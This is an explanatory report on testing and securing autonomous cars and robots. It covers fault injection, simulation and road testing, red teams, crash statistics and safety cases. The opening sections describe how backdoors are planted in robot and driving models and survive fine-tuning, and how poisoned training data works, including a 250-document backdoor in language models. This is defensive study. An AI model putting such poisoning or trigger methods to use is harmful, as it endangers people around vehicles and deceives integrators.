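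Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, looked for parts of robot models where a backdoor would survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the most sensitive parts, such as the one that produces movements. The researchers planted the backdoor only in the stable parts, with everyday objects such as a blue mug as the trigger, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a buyer would.

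| Backdoor | Simulated tasks (LIBERO) | Simulated tasks (SimplerEnv) | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 31.7% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 95.3% | 91.7% | 79.8% |

*Attack success after fine-tuning on clean data*

The success rate combines how badly the robot performs with the trigger present and how normally it performs without it. In one set of simulated tasks, the tampered model succeeded 95.6 per cent of the time without the trigger and 2.0 per cent with it. An untampered model succeeded 96.9 and 96.2 per cent of the time. The attack success rate is therefore

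(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) ≈ 96.6%.

A high rate means that the trigger makes the robot fail, which is easier than making it carry out a task the attacker chooses. The attacker in this experiment had complete control of the model before its release but no access to the buyer's data. A dishonest supplier, or someone who published a tampered model in a public repository, would have that control.

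*AttackVLA* (2025) tested the harder goal on a real robot arm. When triggered, one backdoored model was meant to put a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish, and another was meant to put it on a plate. On average, they did so in half of the trials, a lower rate than in simulation. The two models succeeded only 60 per cent of the time on normal tasks, so a buyer might have rejected them for poor performance.

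A backdoor persists in the same parts of a general model that give it much of its value. An integrator could retrain those parts more heavily to remove hidden behaviour, but this might damage the model's ability to recognise objects and follow instructions.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the model, by changing some of the data that a developer will use to train it. This is called data poisoning.

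Some large image collections consist only of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. The owner of an address can replace a picture after the collection's creators have checked it. Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that buying expired web domains for $60 would have given them control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large collections. Someone at a supplier of recordings could edit the files directly. Workers at an annotation service can usually change labels but not images, so they would need a trigger that already occurs in the data. For example, they could leave out the boxes around pedestrians who carry a certain kind of bag.

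In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) tested whether poisoned data in one driving component could affect another. The first component, a world model, predicts the next few frames of video from the last few. The second, an action module, uses the world model's internal prediction to plan the car's path. The researchers edited an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames of 5 per cent of the training clips, about 1,400 of 28,130. They left the next four frames unedited, so the world model learned that such a rider disappears. They trained the action module only on clean data.

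When the rider appeared in all four opening frames, the world model removed the rider from its prediction in 92.5 per cent of cases. In 90.3 per cent, the action module planned to continue when it should have slowed or stopped. Both failures occurred in 86.2 per cent. The team that built the action module could have inspected its own training data and found nothing wrong. In the few cases where the rider remained in the predicted video, the module still planned to continue about half the time, so the missing rider may not explain every unsafe plan.

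The attacker in this experiment could change only the world model's training data. The researchers edited the rider into recorded clips and measured the planned paths. They did not test whether a real rider would trigger the backdoor or whether a moving car would correct its plan in time.

Inspecting the data may not reveal the poisoning. Every future frame in the poisoned clips was a real recording, so a reviewer who checked only those frames would find nothing wrong. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used an image generator to create triggers that look natural in a road scene, and positioned them to maximize their effect on the model.

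The share of poisoned data in these experiments can be misleading without the size of the dataset. *State Backdoor* (2026) poisoned 10 per cent of the data for each robot task, which was only ten 30-second recordings out of 100. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned, a simulated robot arm carried out the attacker's task 86.4 per cent of the time and completed 95.2 per cent of its normal tasks. However, the method required control of the training process, because it trained the normal and hidden behaviour separately before merging them. Someone who could only sell or label data might need to poison more than 1 per cent.

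Large datasets do not necessarily give much protection against poisoning. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in text models of very different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and it is unclear whether the result holds for driving or robot models.

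If it did, sampling the data would be a weak check. Suppose a company buys a million labelled images, 250 of them poisoned, and re-examines a random 1 per cent. On average, the sample will contain two or three poisoned images. If 3 per cent of the labels are honest mistakes, it will also contain about 300 of those, and the company may have no reason to suspect that a few of the errors were deliberate.

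### What has appeared in products

Researchers proved that they could exploit the code flaws in the Jeep, the Leaf and the Unitree robots, all machines that people had already bought. Attackers have also put malicious files in public model repositories. In early 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run hidden code when loaded, although researchers had uploaded some of these as tests. This is an ordinary software attack that does not depend on what the model has learned, and a file scanner can often detect it.

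There seems to be no public case of a backdoor planted in the learned model of a commercial car or robot. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a failure caused by a trigger could look like an ordinary detection error, and public recall reports rarely describe training data. However, an attacker who can enter a robot through an unprotected control page has little reason to try the harder task of poisoning its training. A backdoor would be more useful to someone who wanted the failure to look like an accident.

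### Lists of components

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, usually with the supplier and version of each. It helps an integrator find known flaws in outside code. When a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, became public in December 2021, many companies had to search their products to find which ones contained the library. Such a list would also show an integrator that Apollo includes RTKLIB, or that several robots share the same firmware.

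The list is less useful for flaws that nobody has reported, such as the overflow in Autoware's image check before Cheng and colleagues found it. It also leaves out how components can affect one another. A complete list for the Jeep would have included the head unit and the gateway, but not that the head unit could reprogram the gateway. There may also be no update that fixes a known flaw in a listed component. Modern Robotics describes a new database of flaws in robots, drones and AI software, in which only 127 of the 255 robot-specific records had a confirmed fix.

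The main formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. An entry can include a model's name, version and developer, the model it was adapted from, and the data used to train it. It can also contain a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, so the integrator can detect tampering during delivery. But in the attack that Zhou and colleagues tested, the attacker alters the model before its release, so the supplier would calculate the fingerprint from the tampered file and the integrator's check would find no mismatch.

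Little can also be learned from a dataset's name about what a model learned from the data. Shuai and colleagues used clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, for both the clean and the poisoned versions of their world model. A list that gave only the collection's name and the number of clips would have had the same entry for both versions. Someone with the original clips could have detected the editing by comparing fingerprints of the individual clips, but with private data the supplier may hold the only copy of the originals.

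Model lists are more useful after someone has discovered a problem. If a base model has a backdoor, an integrator with accurate records can identify every vehicle that uses a model adapted from it, even if that model was later fine-tuned on clean data. ODNI also recommends finding out who had access to a model and its data, which could help investigators trace where tampering occurred. These records don't describe how a model behaves, so two models with the same entry can still respond differently to a rider in a yellow helmet.

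## Tests that find weak components and bad interactions

The integrator has to test a model to learn how it behaves, and different tests expose different faults. Testing a detector on recorded images can show that it misses pedestrians in fog, but not whether the car would then hit one. A simulated drive can show the collision, but the simulation may leave out a delay in the real brake controller.

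### Testing a learned model on its own

The basic test of a detector is to run it on labelled images from outside its training data and count missed objects and false alarms. Most of these images show ordinary conditions, so developers add some recorded at night, in snow or other rare conditions. They also digitally add blur, noise or artificial fog to ordinary images, which need no new labels. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to three standard image collections, and the performance of common detectors fell to as little as 30 to 60 per cent of its usual level. However, digital fog only approximates real fog, and a model can learn to cope with the digital version but still fail in the real one.

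A single score for the whole test set can also hide a fault. Suppose the set contains 9,500 pedestrians by day and 500 at night. The old detector finds 99 per cent of the daytime pedestrians and 80 per cent of those at night, which is 98.05 per cent overall. An update raises the daytime figure to 99.6 per cent but lowers the night figure to 72 per cent. The overall score rises to 98.22 per cent, although the detector now misses 140 pedestrians at night instead of 100.

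Splitting the results by condition reveals the change. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), from the American research centre Sandia National Laboratories, recommends separate results for groups that are especially important or that the data may underrepresent. But the groups quickly become small when conditions are combined. If light, weather, distance, posture and clothing each have four possible values, there are 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 pedestrians would provide fewer than ten for each on average.

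Metamorphic testing needs no labels. The tester makes a change that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun used this method on Apollo's lidar detector in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019). They scattered extra points outside the area where the car could drive, then checked whether the detector still found every object it had found in the original scan. It lost at least one object in 2.7 per cent of 1,000 scans when they added ten points, and in 33.5 per cent when they added 1,000.

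Nobody had to label the scans, so the researchers could run thousands of comparisons. But the method cannot detect a consistent mistake. A detector that never recognizes wheelchair users would pass, because it misses them both before and after the change. The tester also has to be sure that the change doesn't alter the correct answer. Mirroring an image is fine for testing whether a system detects pedestrians, but not whether it reads turn arrows, because a left-turn arrow becomes a right-turn arrow.

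### Searching for crashes in simulation

Scenario search looks for scenes in which the whole driving system fails. Engineers describe each scene with numbers, such as the amount of cloud and the path and speed of every other vehicle. A program then works through these steps:

1. Start with a few ordinary scenes.
2. Choose one, favouring those that came closest to a violation, and change some of its numbers.
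3. Run the new scene in a simulator, with the driving software in control.
4. If the car crashes, save the scene. If not, score how close it came to crashing.
5. If the new scene scores as more dangerous than the one it came from, keep it for further changes.
6. Return to step 2 until the time runs out.

Suppose another car merges ahead and the smallest gap is 6 metres. If a faster merge reduces the gap to 4 metres, the program keeps that version and changes it again. If a later merge increases the gap to 9 metres, the program discards it.

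The search tends to return to whichever weakness it finds first. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) notes that AV-Fuzzer, an earlier search tool, finds mostly one type of collision. Developers learn little about the rest of the system from repeated versions of the same crash.

### Searching for crashes caused by one module

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, changed the score so that the search looks for crashes caused by a module the tester chooses. The new score is

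(error of the chosen module − average error of the other modules) − smallest distance to another object,

with the errors added up over the last half-second of the scene. If two scenes both end with a gap of 2 metres, the search prefers the one in which only the chosen module was wrong.

*MoDitector* calculates these errors with a separate check for each module. For detection, it compares detected objects with their true positions in the simulator. For planning, it checks whether the planned path crosses any predicted path, and for control, it compares the self-driving car's movement with the plan. Prediction is harder to judge because it starts from the detector's output. If the detector places another car a metre too far to the left, *MoDitector* shifts that car's true path a metre to the left before comparing it with the prediction, so that the detector's error isn't counted as a prediction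 error.

The researchers tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They compared *MoDitector* with random changes, AV-Fuzzer, and BehAVExplor, a tool that searches for varied driving behaviour.

| Search method | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.7 | 23.3 | 34.0 | 4.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 13.0 | 25.3 | 29.3 | 6.7 |
| BehAVExplor | 18.3 | 19.3 | 34.3 | 7.0 |
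| *MoDitector* | 55.3 | 75.3 | 71.7 | 14.3 |

*Crashes in which only the named module was in error*

Each figure is an average over three three-hour runs, summed across four traffic situations, such as joining a motorway and turning left at a junction without signals. The two older tools did little better than random changes at finding planning crashes, but the researchers had to adapt both from another driving system and simulator, which may have weakened them. Much of *MoDitector*'s advantage comes from its new score. When the researchers removed the module-error part of that score, prediction crashes fell from 75.3 to 33.

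These counts are not failure rates, and two crashes may come from the same fault. They are also a poor way to rank the modules, because each module has a different error threshold. The planner is in error if its path touches a single predicted position, while the detector can be moderately inaccurate without exceeding its limit.

To check that they had blamed the right module, the researchers reran each crash with that module's output corrected. This prevented 89 per cent of the perception and prediction crashes and all of the planning and control crashes. The planning and control result is weak evidence, because the "correct" output there was to brake immediately, which would prevent many crashes whatever their cause.

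*MoDitector* also discards every crash in which more than one module was in error. In a preliminary study, the two older tools produced 363 collisions, and 237 of them did not meet the single-module rule. The discarded crashes are the ones most likely to involve a bad interaction, so a developer can use *MoDitector* to find a weak component but needs another method to study how components fail together.

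### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a signal or component and observing how the rest of the system responds. The problems it can reveal depend on where the fault enters.

Tian and colleagues tested Apollo in the SORA-SVL simulator by corrupting its sensor data. Their search program adjusted the settings of each fault, such as the length and angle of raindrops on the lens, and favoured settings that moved the car closer to a collision or farther from its normal path. It found more violations than random settings did.

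The researchers also ran the same search with corruptions from a standard test set. Brightening the image caused 9.6 violations per 100 scenes, compared with 28.1 for their own model of an overexposed camera. Misaligning the two sensors' data caused 52.5, compared with 95.9 for their model of sensors knocked out of position. A standard set can therefore understate the danger of a fault, although the difference may be partly due to how severe each method allowed the fault to become.

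Tests can also inject a fault after perception, because the planner receives the same incomplete list of vehicles whether a broken lens, a training gap or an attacker removed one. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test a simulated car crossing a junction while five vehicles with right of way approached. The traffic ran in the OpenDS simulator and the control software in MATLAB. In 9,661 of 18,356 runs, a program could alter the information that perception passed to control.

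| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| Real vehicle missing | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| False vehicle added | 2.23 |
| Information delayed | 1.81 |
| Distances wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. They were only about 0.01 without injected errors, so most runs ended safely even with the worst errors.

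The individual errors behind these averages had very different effects. Rotating the positions by 10 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 4.14, but the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect either, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Hiding the third vehicle, or adding a false one in its place, cut the odds to about a quarter of normal. A tester who tried only errors involving that vehicle might conclude that detection errors make the car safer. The researchers attribute such differences to the layout of the junction and the traffic, which were the same in every run.

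The table probably understates the danger of a fault when it is present. In half of the test conditions, the program determined once, at the start of each run, whether the fault would occur, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent. On average, only about 18 per cent of those runs would have contained a fault.

This also casts doubt on the study's other measure, the car's smallest distance from another vehicle. In those conditions, the smallest distance averaged 1.73 metres less than the 8.62 metres measured without injection. If faults in 18 per cent of the runs had caused the whole reduction, each would have had to shorten the distance by about 9.5 metres, more than the original distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds seem less affected, because they did not rise when faults were rare.

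Random errors test a system less well than deliberately chosen ones, because a small random error seldom occurs at a moment when it matters. Wang and colleagues took 100 scenes in which Pylot had driven safely and added random errors to one module's output. Shifting predicted positions by up to 0.1 metres caused about 1 per cent of runs to fail, and shifting them by up to 1 metre caused 45 per cent to fail. Changing the detected boxes by up to 10 per cent caused only 3 per cent to fail.

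### Adding real hardware

Simulation can miss faults that depend on the vehicle's own equipment. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on an ordinary computer and controls a simulated car. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real parts, such as the vehicle's computer or brake controller, and sends them simulated signals. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on a track while its software responds to partly or wholly simulated surroundings.

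These tests can expose timing faults. A detector may deliver obstacle positions in time for the planner on a fast workstation but too late on the vehicle's own computer. A hardware-in-the-loop test would reveal the delay if the simulated scene were crowded enough to slow the detector.

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test driving systems, each at a different company. Eight described testing that moved between simulation and real hardware. One engineer said a model could behave differently after being converted to run on the vehicle's smaller computer. Developers often make a model faster by storing its numbers less precisely, which can push a pedestrian's detection score below the tracker's threshold. Results of tests run before the conversion therefore do not fully apply to the model in the car.

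Intermittent failures were harder to deal with. One tester described critical ones that the team struggled to reproduce under identical conditions. Finding the cause often required the test team, the system's owners and suppliers to work together, and none of the interviewees had a general solution. Complete vehicle logs can help, but another engineer had trouble getting them from cars in other regions, partly because of restrictions on moving data across borders. An integrator may therefore need to agree with each supplier in advance on which data the supplier will record and share.

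The names of these tests do not specify exactly which parts are real and which are simulated. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating this separately for the road and weather, other road users, sensing, positioning, vehicle motion, and the computer with its software. For example, a hardware-in-the-loop test may bypass the camera and send simulated images to the real computer, so it would reveal a slow computer but not a dirty camera.

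### The gap between simulation and road

A simulator gives false confidence when the simulated car passes a test that the real car would fail, and a false alarm when the simulated car fails a test that the real car would pass.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured both effects with a small indoor car and its digital copy. They tested two driving systems. One had separate modules and used fixed rules to find obstacles with lidar. The other was an end-to-end neural network that had learned to steer from real camera images.

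The researchers ran matching scenes in simulation, on the real track, and in two set-ups that combined both. In one, the real car moved but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

| Failed runs | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
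| Modular system, difficult track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, difficult track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On an easier track, both systems succeeded every time in all four set-ups, so testing only on that track would have made the simulator look reliable.

On the difficult track, the modular system failed because its lidar detected obstacles late. When the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions, the system completed all eight real runs. The simulator had hidden this fault by supplying ideal lidar data. The end-to-end system performed worse in simulation than in reality, probably because the simulated images differed from its training images, a distribution shift caused by the simulator itself. In the unfamiliar room, the simulation did not reproduce the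 visual differences that disrupted the real car's driving.

Because the direction of the error changed, an integrator could not correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin to the simulated results.

The simulated car's motion also had large errors. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 30 per cent farther than the real car. Its turning radius was 45 per cent too small on left turns but only 14 per cent too small on right turns, because the real car steered unevenly and the digital copy did not. Testing the real car with simulated sensors almost eliminated these errors but reproduced few of the real outcomes on the difficult track. Mixed reality matched the number of failures in every case, which suggests that realistic sensor data mattered more here than realistic motion.

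Each result comes from only three to eight runs with a small car, a simple course and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic. The researchers expect similar problems, though perhaps larger or smaller, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators.

Of the 235 studies reviewed in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, 76 per cent propose ways to reduce the gap between simulation and the real world. Only 61 studies report more than one type of measure, such as the realism of the sensor data together with the car's behaviour or safety. More convincing images do not necessarily make a simulated car pass and fail the same tests as a real one.

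Repeating simulated failures on a real vehicle is a more direct check. Tian and colleagues did this for Apollo. Because they started with simulated failures, their test could reveal false alarms but not real failures that the simulator had missed. To look for those, an integrator can recreate the conditions of real failures in the simulator and check whether the simulated car also fails.

### Red teams

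A red team examines a system as an attacker would. Driving tests seldom include a forged software update or a hidden trigger, so they are unlikely to find the weaknesses a red team looks for. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* divides the red team's work into the software and data storage around the model, the model's performance, and attacks on the model. It also rates how much the team needs each kind of access.

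| Access | Surrounding software | Model's performance | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Model's source code | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| Model as installed | Critical | High | High |
| Documentation | Medium | Medium | Medium |

"Critical" means the team cannot complete that part satisfactorily without the access. An integrator that receives only an installed model and its documentation therefore cannot fully assess the model's performance or resistance to attack. The integrator may need a purchase contract that grants access to the training data. If the supplier refuses, the team can use substitute data, but its report should state what the team could not assess and the risk this leaves.

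A team's access can determine whether it finds anything. Without the training data, a team could have found the backdoor created by the poisoned driving clips only by guessing its trigger. Design documents for the Jeep might have revealed the route through its gateway.

Even with full access, a red team finds only what its members think to try in the time available. Its results also apply only to the version it tested, and a supplier's next update may change the parts it examined.

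### A test plan for a new camera

Suppose a supplier stops making the front camera for a driverless taxi, and the integrator chooses a replacement from another company. The new camera produces sharper images and meets its specification. The integrator could plan its tests around what might go wrong.

| Possible fault | Test that could catch it | Why another test could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses more pedestrians in the new night images | Labelled images from the new camera, with results split by light | The overall score may still rise |
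| Small changes in brightness make detections disappear | Metamorphic test that varies the brightness | The labelled set may show each scene at only one brightness |
| The camera points a few degrees to one side | Fault injection in simulation, in both directions | The detector still finds the objects in each image |
| Larger images slow the detector | Hardware-in-the-loop test with crowded scenes | A workstation is faster than the vehicle's computer |
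| Timestamps mark the end of each exposure instead of the start | Bench test with a light that flashes at known times | Simulated images usually have exact timestamps |
| The camera accepts altered software | Red team with the design documents | Driving tests include no malicious updates |
| The camera slows down in the dark and the tracker loses pedestrians | Complete vehicle on a dark test track | Each component passes its own test |

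The integrator has to test the effect of a misdirected camera on its own driving system, because results from another system may not apply. The fault rarely mattered in Apollo, which took its distances from the lidar. In the junction experiment by Nascimento and colleagues, rotating the camera 10 degrees to the right greatly increased collisions, because the control software had no other source of positions.

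The last fault in the table comes from an assumption about time. Both cameras normally send 30 images a second. In the dark, the new one lengthens its exposures to reduce noise and sends only ten, as its specification allows. The tracker deletes an object after 0.25 seconds without a detection. With the old camera, the detector had to miss seven images in a row for that to happen, but with the new one it has to miss only two. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 20 per cent of night images, and the misses are independent, the chances of such a run starting at any given image are

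old camera: 0.2⁷ ≈ 1 in 78,000
new camera: 0.2² = 1 in 25.

A pedestrian in view for five seconds would then probably disappear from the tracker's output at least once. Real misses tend to come in groups, so the old camera's figure is too optimistic, but the new camera still leaves much less margin for missed detections.

The tests on individual components would not reveal this fault, because the new images are sharper, the detector is no less accurate on each one, and the tracker is unchanged. A simulation that always supplies 30 images a second or a hardware-in-the-loop test that bypasses the camera would also miss it. Driving the complete vehicle towards a moving dummy on a dark track would reveal it.

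Once the engineers know about the slowdown, they can add it to the simulator and search for the scenes where it is most dangerous. They could also let the tracker wait 0.45 seconds before deleting an object. The detector would then have to miss the object in four images in a row, which has a 1 in 625 chance of happening. But the tracker would also keep reporting people for longer after they left the road, so the engineers would have to repeat the driving tests to check for unnecessary braking.

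## How much a test result proves

Suppose the taxi with the new camera and the adjusted tracker then stops for the dummy in all 300 night runs on the test track. The engineers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than about one in a hundred runs like these, but not that it will always stop.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

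(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three puts an upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate of a system that completes *n* trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test cannot establish that. One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to about 6.3.

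Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

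A car twice as safe as the average human driver would probably fail this test, which requires covering 275 million miles without a death. Its chance of passing is 22 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a car exactly as safe as the average driver and 74 per cent for one ten times as safe.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to put an upper limit on the injury rate. Companies can therefore publish meaningful injury statistics long before they can say much about deaths.

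### When the evidence stops applying

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing surroundings can make this assumption false. An update may remove one fault and add another, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. Strictly, the count of clean miles restarts from zero after an update.

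A fleet may never drive enough miles on one software version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses 648 Waymo crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, covering three main software versions and an estimated 116 million driverless miles, or an average of about 39 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, that many miles would only put an upper limit of about 7.7 per 100 million miles on the death rate, seven times the human figure.

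Moving to a new city also changes the risk. Dividing the same study's crash counts by its mileage estimates gives about 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco and 10.2 in Austin. Many of these crashes were trivial. The Austin figure is also probably too high, because the study divided recent miles among cities in proportion to all the miles Waymo had ever driven in each, which undercounts recent miles in a newer market like Austin. But a company that had tested only in Phoenix could not have assumed that its crash rate there would hold elsewhere.

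Switching to a part from a new supplier creates the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The taxi might have driven 50 million miles with its old camera, but those miles don't show how it will perform with a new one that slows down in the dark.

Evidence from the old version still has some value if the integrator can argue that the change did not make anything worse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe statistical methods that carry confidence over to the new one under that condition. The condition is hard to support, since Waymo presumably believed its August release was an improvement. Salako and Muhammad also describe a more cautious approach, in which a company deploys a few vehicles and adds more only as safe miles accumulate.

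Test records can limit what an assessor may conclude. In a worked example, Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If only 500 of those decisions involved a real danger, the monitor missed one danger in 250, although its overall error rate was one in 12,500. A log that recorded the four mistakes without their type would not show this difference. Salako and Muhammad found that even when assessors try to use such incomplete logs cautiously, they can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

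Even a complete log leaves some outcomes uncertain. When a monitor triggers the brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Engineers have to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation.

### Rare cases and attackers

Suppose a certain object beside the road makes a car crash with probability *q*, and the car meets that object by chance *f* times per mile. A clean record bounds only the product of the two:

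*f* × *q* ≤ 3/*n*.

A record of 275 million miles without a crash would be unsurprising even if a particular object caused a crash every time it appeared, as long as it appeared less than once in about 92 million miles. An attacker can place such an object deliberately, and the record hardly limits *q*, the chance that the object then causes a crash.

Searching for dangerous scenes is a better way to find such weaknesses, but it does not show how often the system will fail. Zhao and colleagues note that even if a developer has tested every category of scene on a list, the remaining risk is unknown, because nobody has established how often each scene occurs. They cite a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these may improve reliability less than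 fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. For security, the rarer fault can matter more, because an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so at will.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has driven almost as many miles as RAND's calculation requires. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

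Waymo did the analysis itself. It counted its crashes from the reports that federal regulators require, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it used police records and mileage data from the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

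One adjustment favours Waymo. People do not report every injury crash to the police, so the company raised the human rate on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower. Crashes in which an airbag went off were 82 per cent less frequent, a figure that involves no such adjustment.

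The reduction varies widely between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human average, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. That average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's advantage over attentive drivers would be smaller, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, which is needed to calculate their crash rate.

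IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study, supports the general finding. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute's researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower overall but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where its cars drove few miles. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. The institute's analysis was independent, but the crash reports and the mileage both came from Waymo.

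Neither study establishes how Waymo compares on deaths. The company says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit several vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo car.

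### A low crash rate with repeated failures

Waymo's crash record and the federal recall query over its conduct around school buses are compatible, because passing a stopped bus is dangerous but seldom causes a crash. Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and wrongly passes it one time in 50. Over 271 million miles, it would commit about 540 violations. If one violation in 500 injured a child, that would add about one crash to Waymo's 182 and barely change its rate of 0.67 per million miles.

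The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway construction closures. It also pools all of Waymo's software versions, so a fault that lasted two months in one release would hardly change the result. Waymo explains that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. That is a sound statistical reason, but readers can't tell from the average whether the latest release is better or worse than the one before.

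Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but different drivers do it for different reasons. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation until the company repairs the software. A repair that works then corrects the mistake in every car within days or weeks. Crash rates are the right measure of whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer overall, but a regulator checking whether a particular repair worked needs the failure rate in that particular situation.

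### Safety cases

Because no single number can establish that a system is safe, developers and regulators increasingly rely on safety cases. A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones until test results, calculations or other evidence can support each of them. For the driverless taxi, the main claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night. That depends on four smaller claims, each with its own assumptions: the detector finds people in the dark, the tracker keeps following them, the planner leaves enough room, and the brakes respond in time.

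One assumption might be that the tracker receives 30 images a second. A reviewer who compared that assumption with the new camera's specification would find the conflict that the component tests missed.

The reliability of a safety case depends on how hard people have looked for its flaws. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had already assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Salako and Muhammad mention a newer approach, Assurance 2.0, in which the case must explicitly address "defeaters", or specific reasons a claim might be false.

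Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release new software, and later uses the crash comparison to check that process. This is the right order, because crash statistics for a release exist only after the public has been exposed to it.

### What the standards require

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software | Second edition, 2018 |
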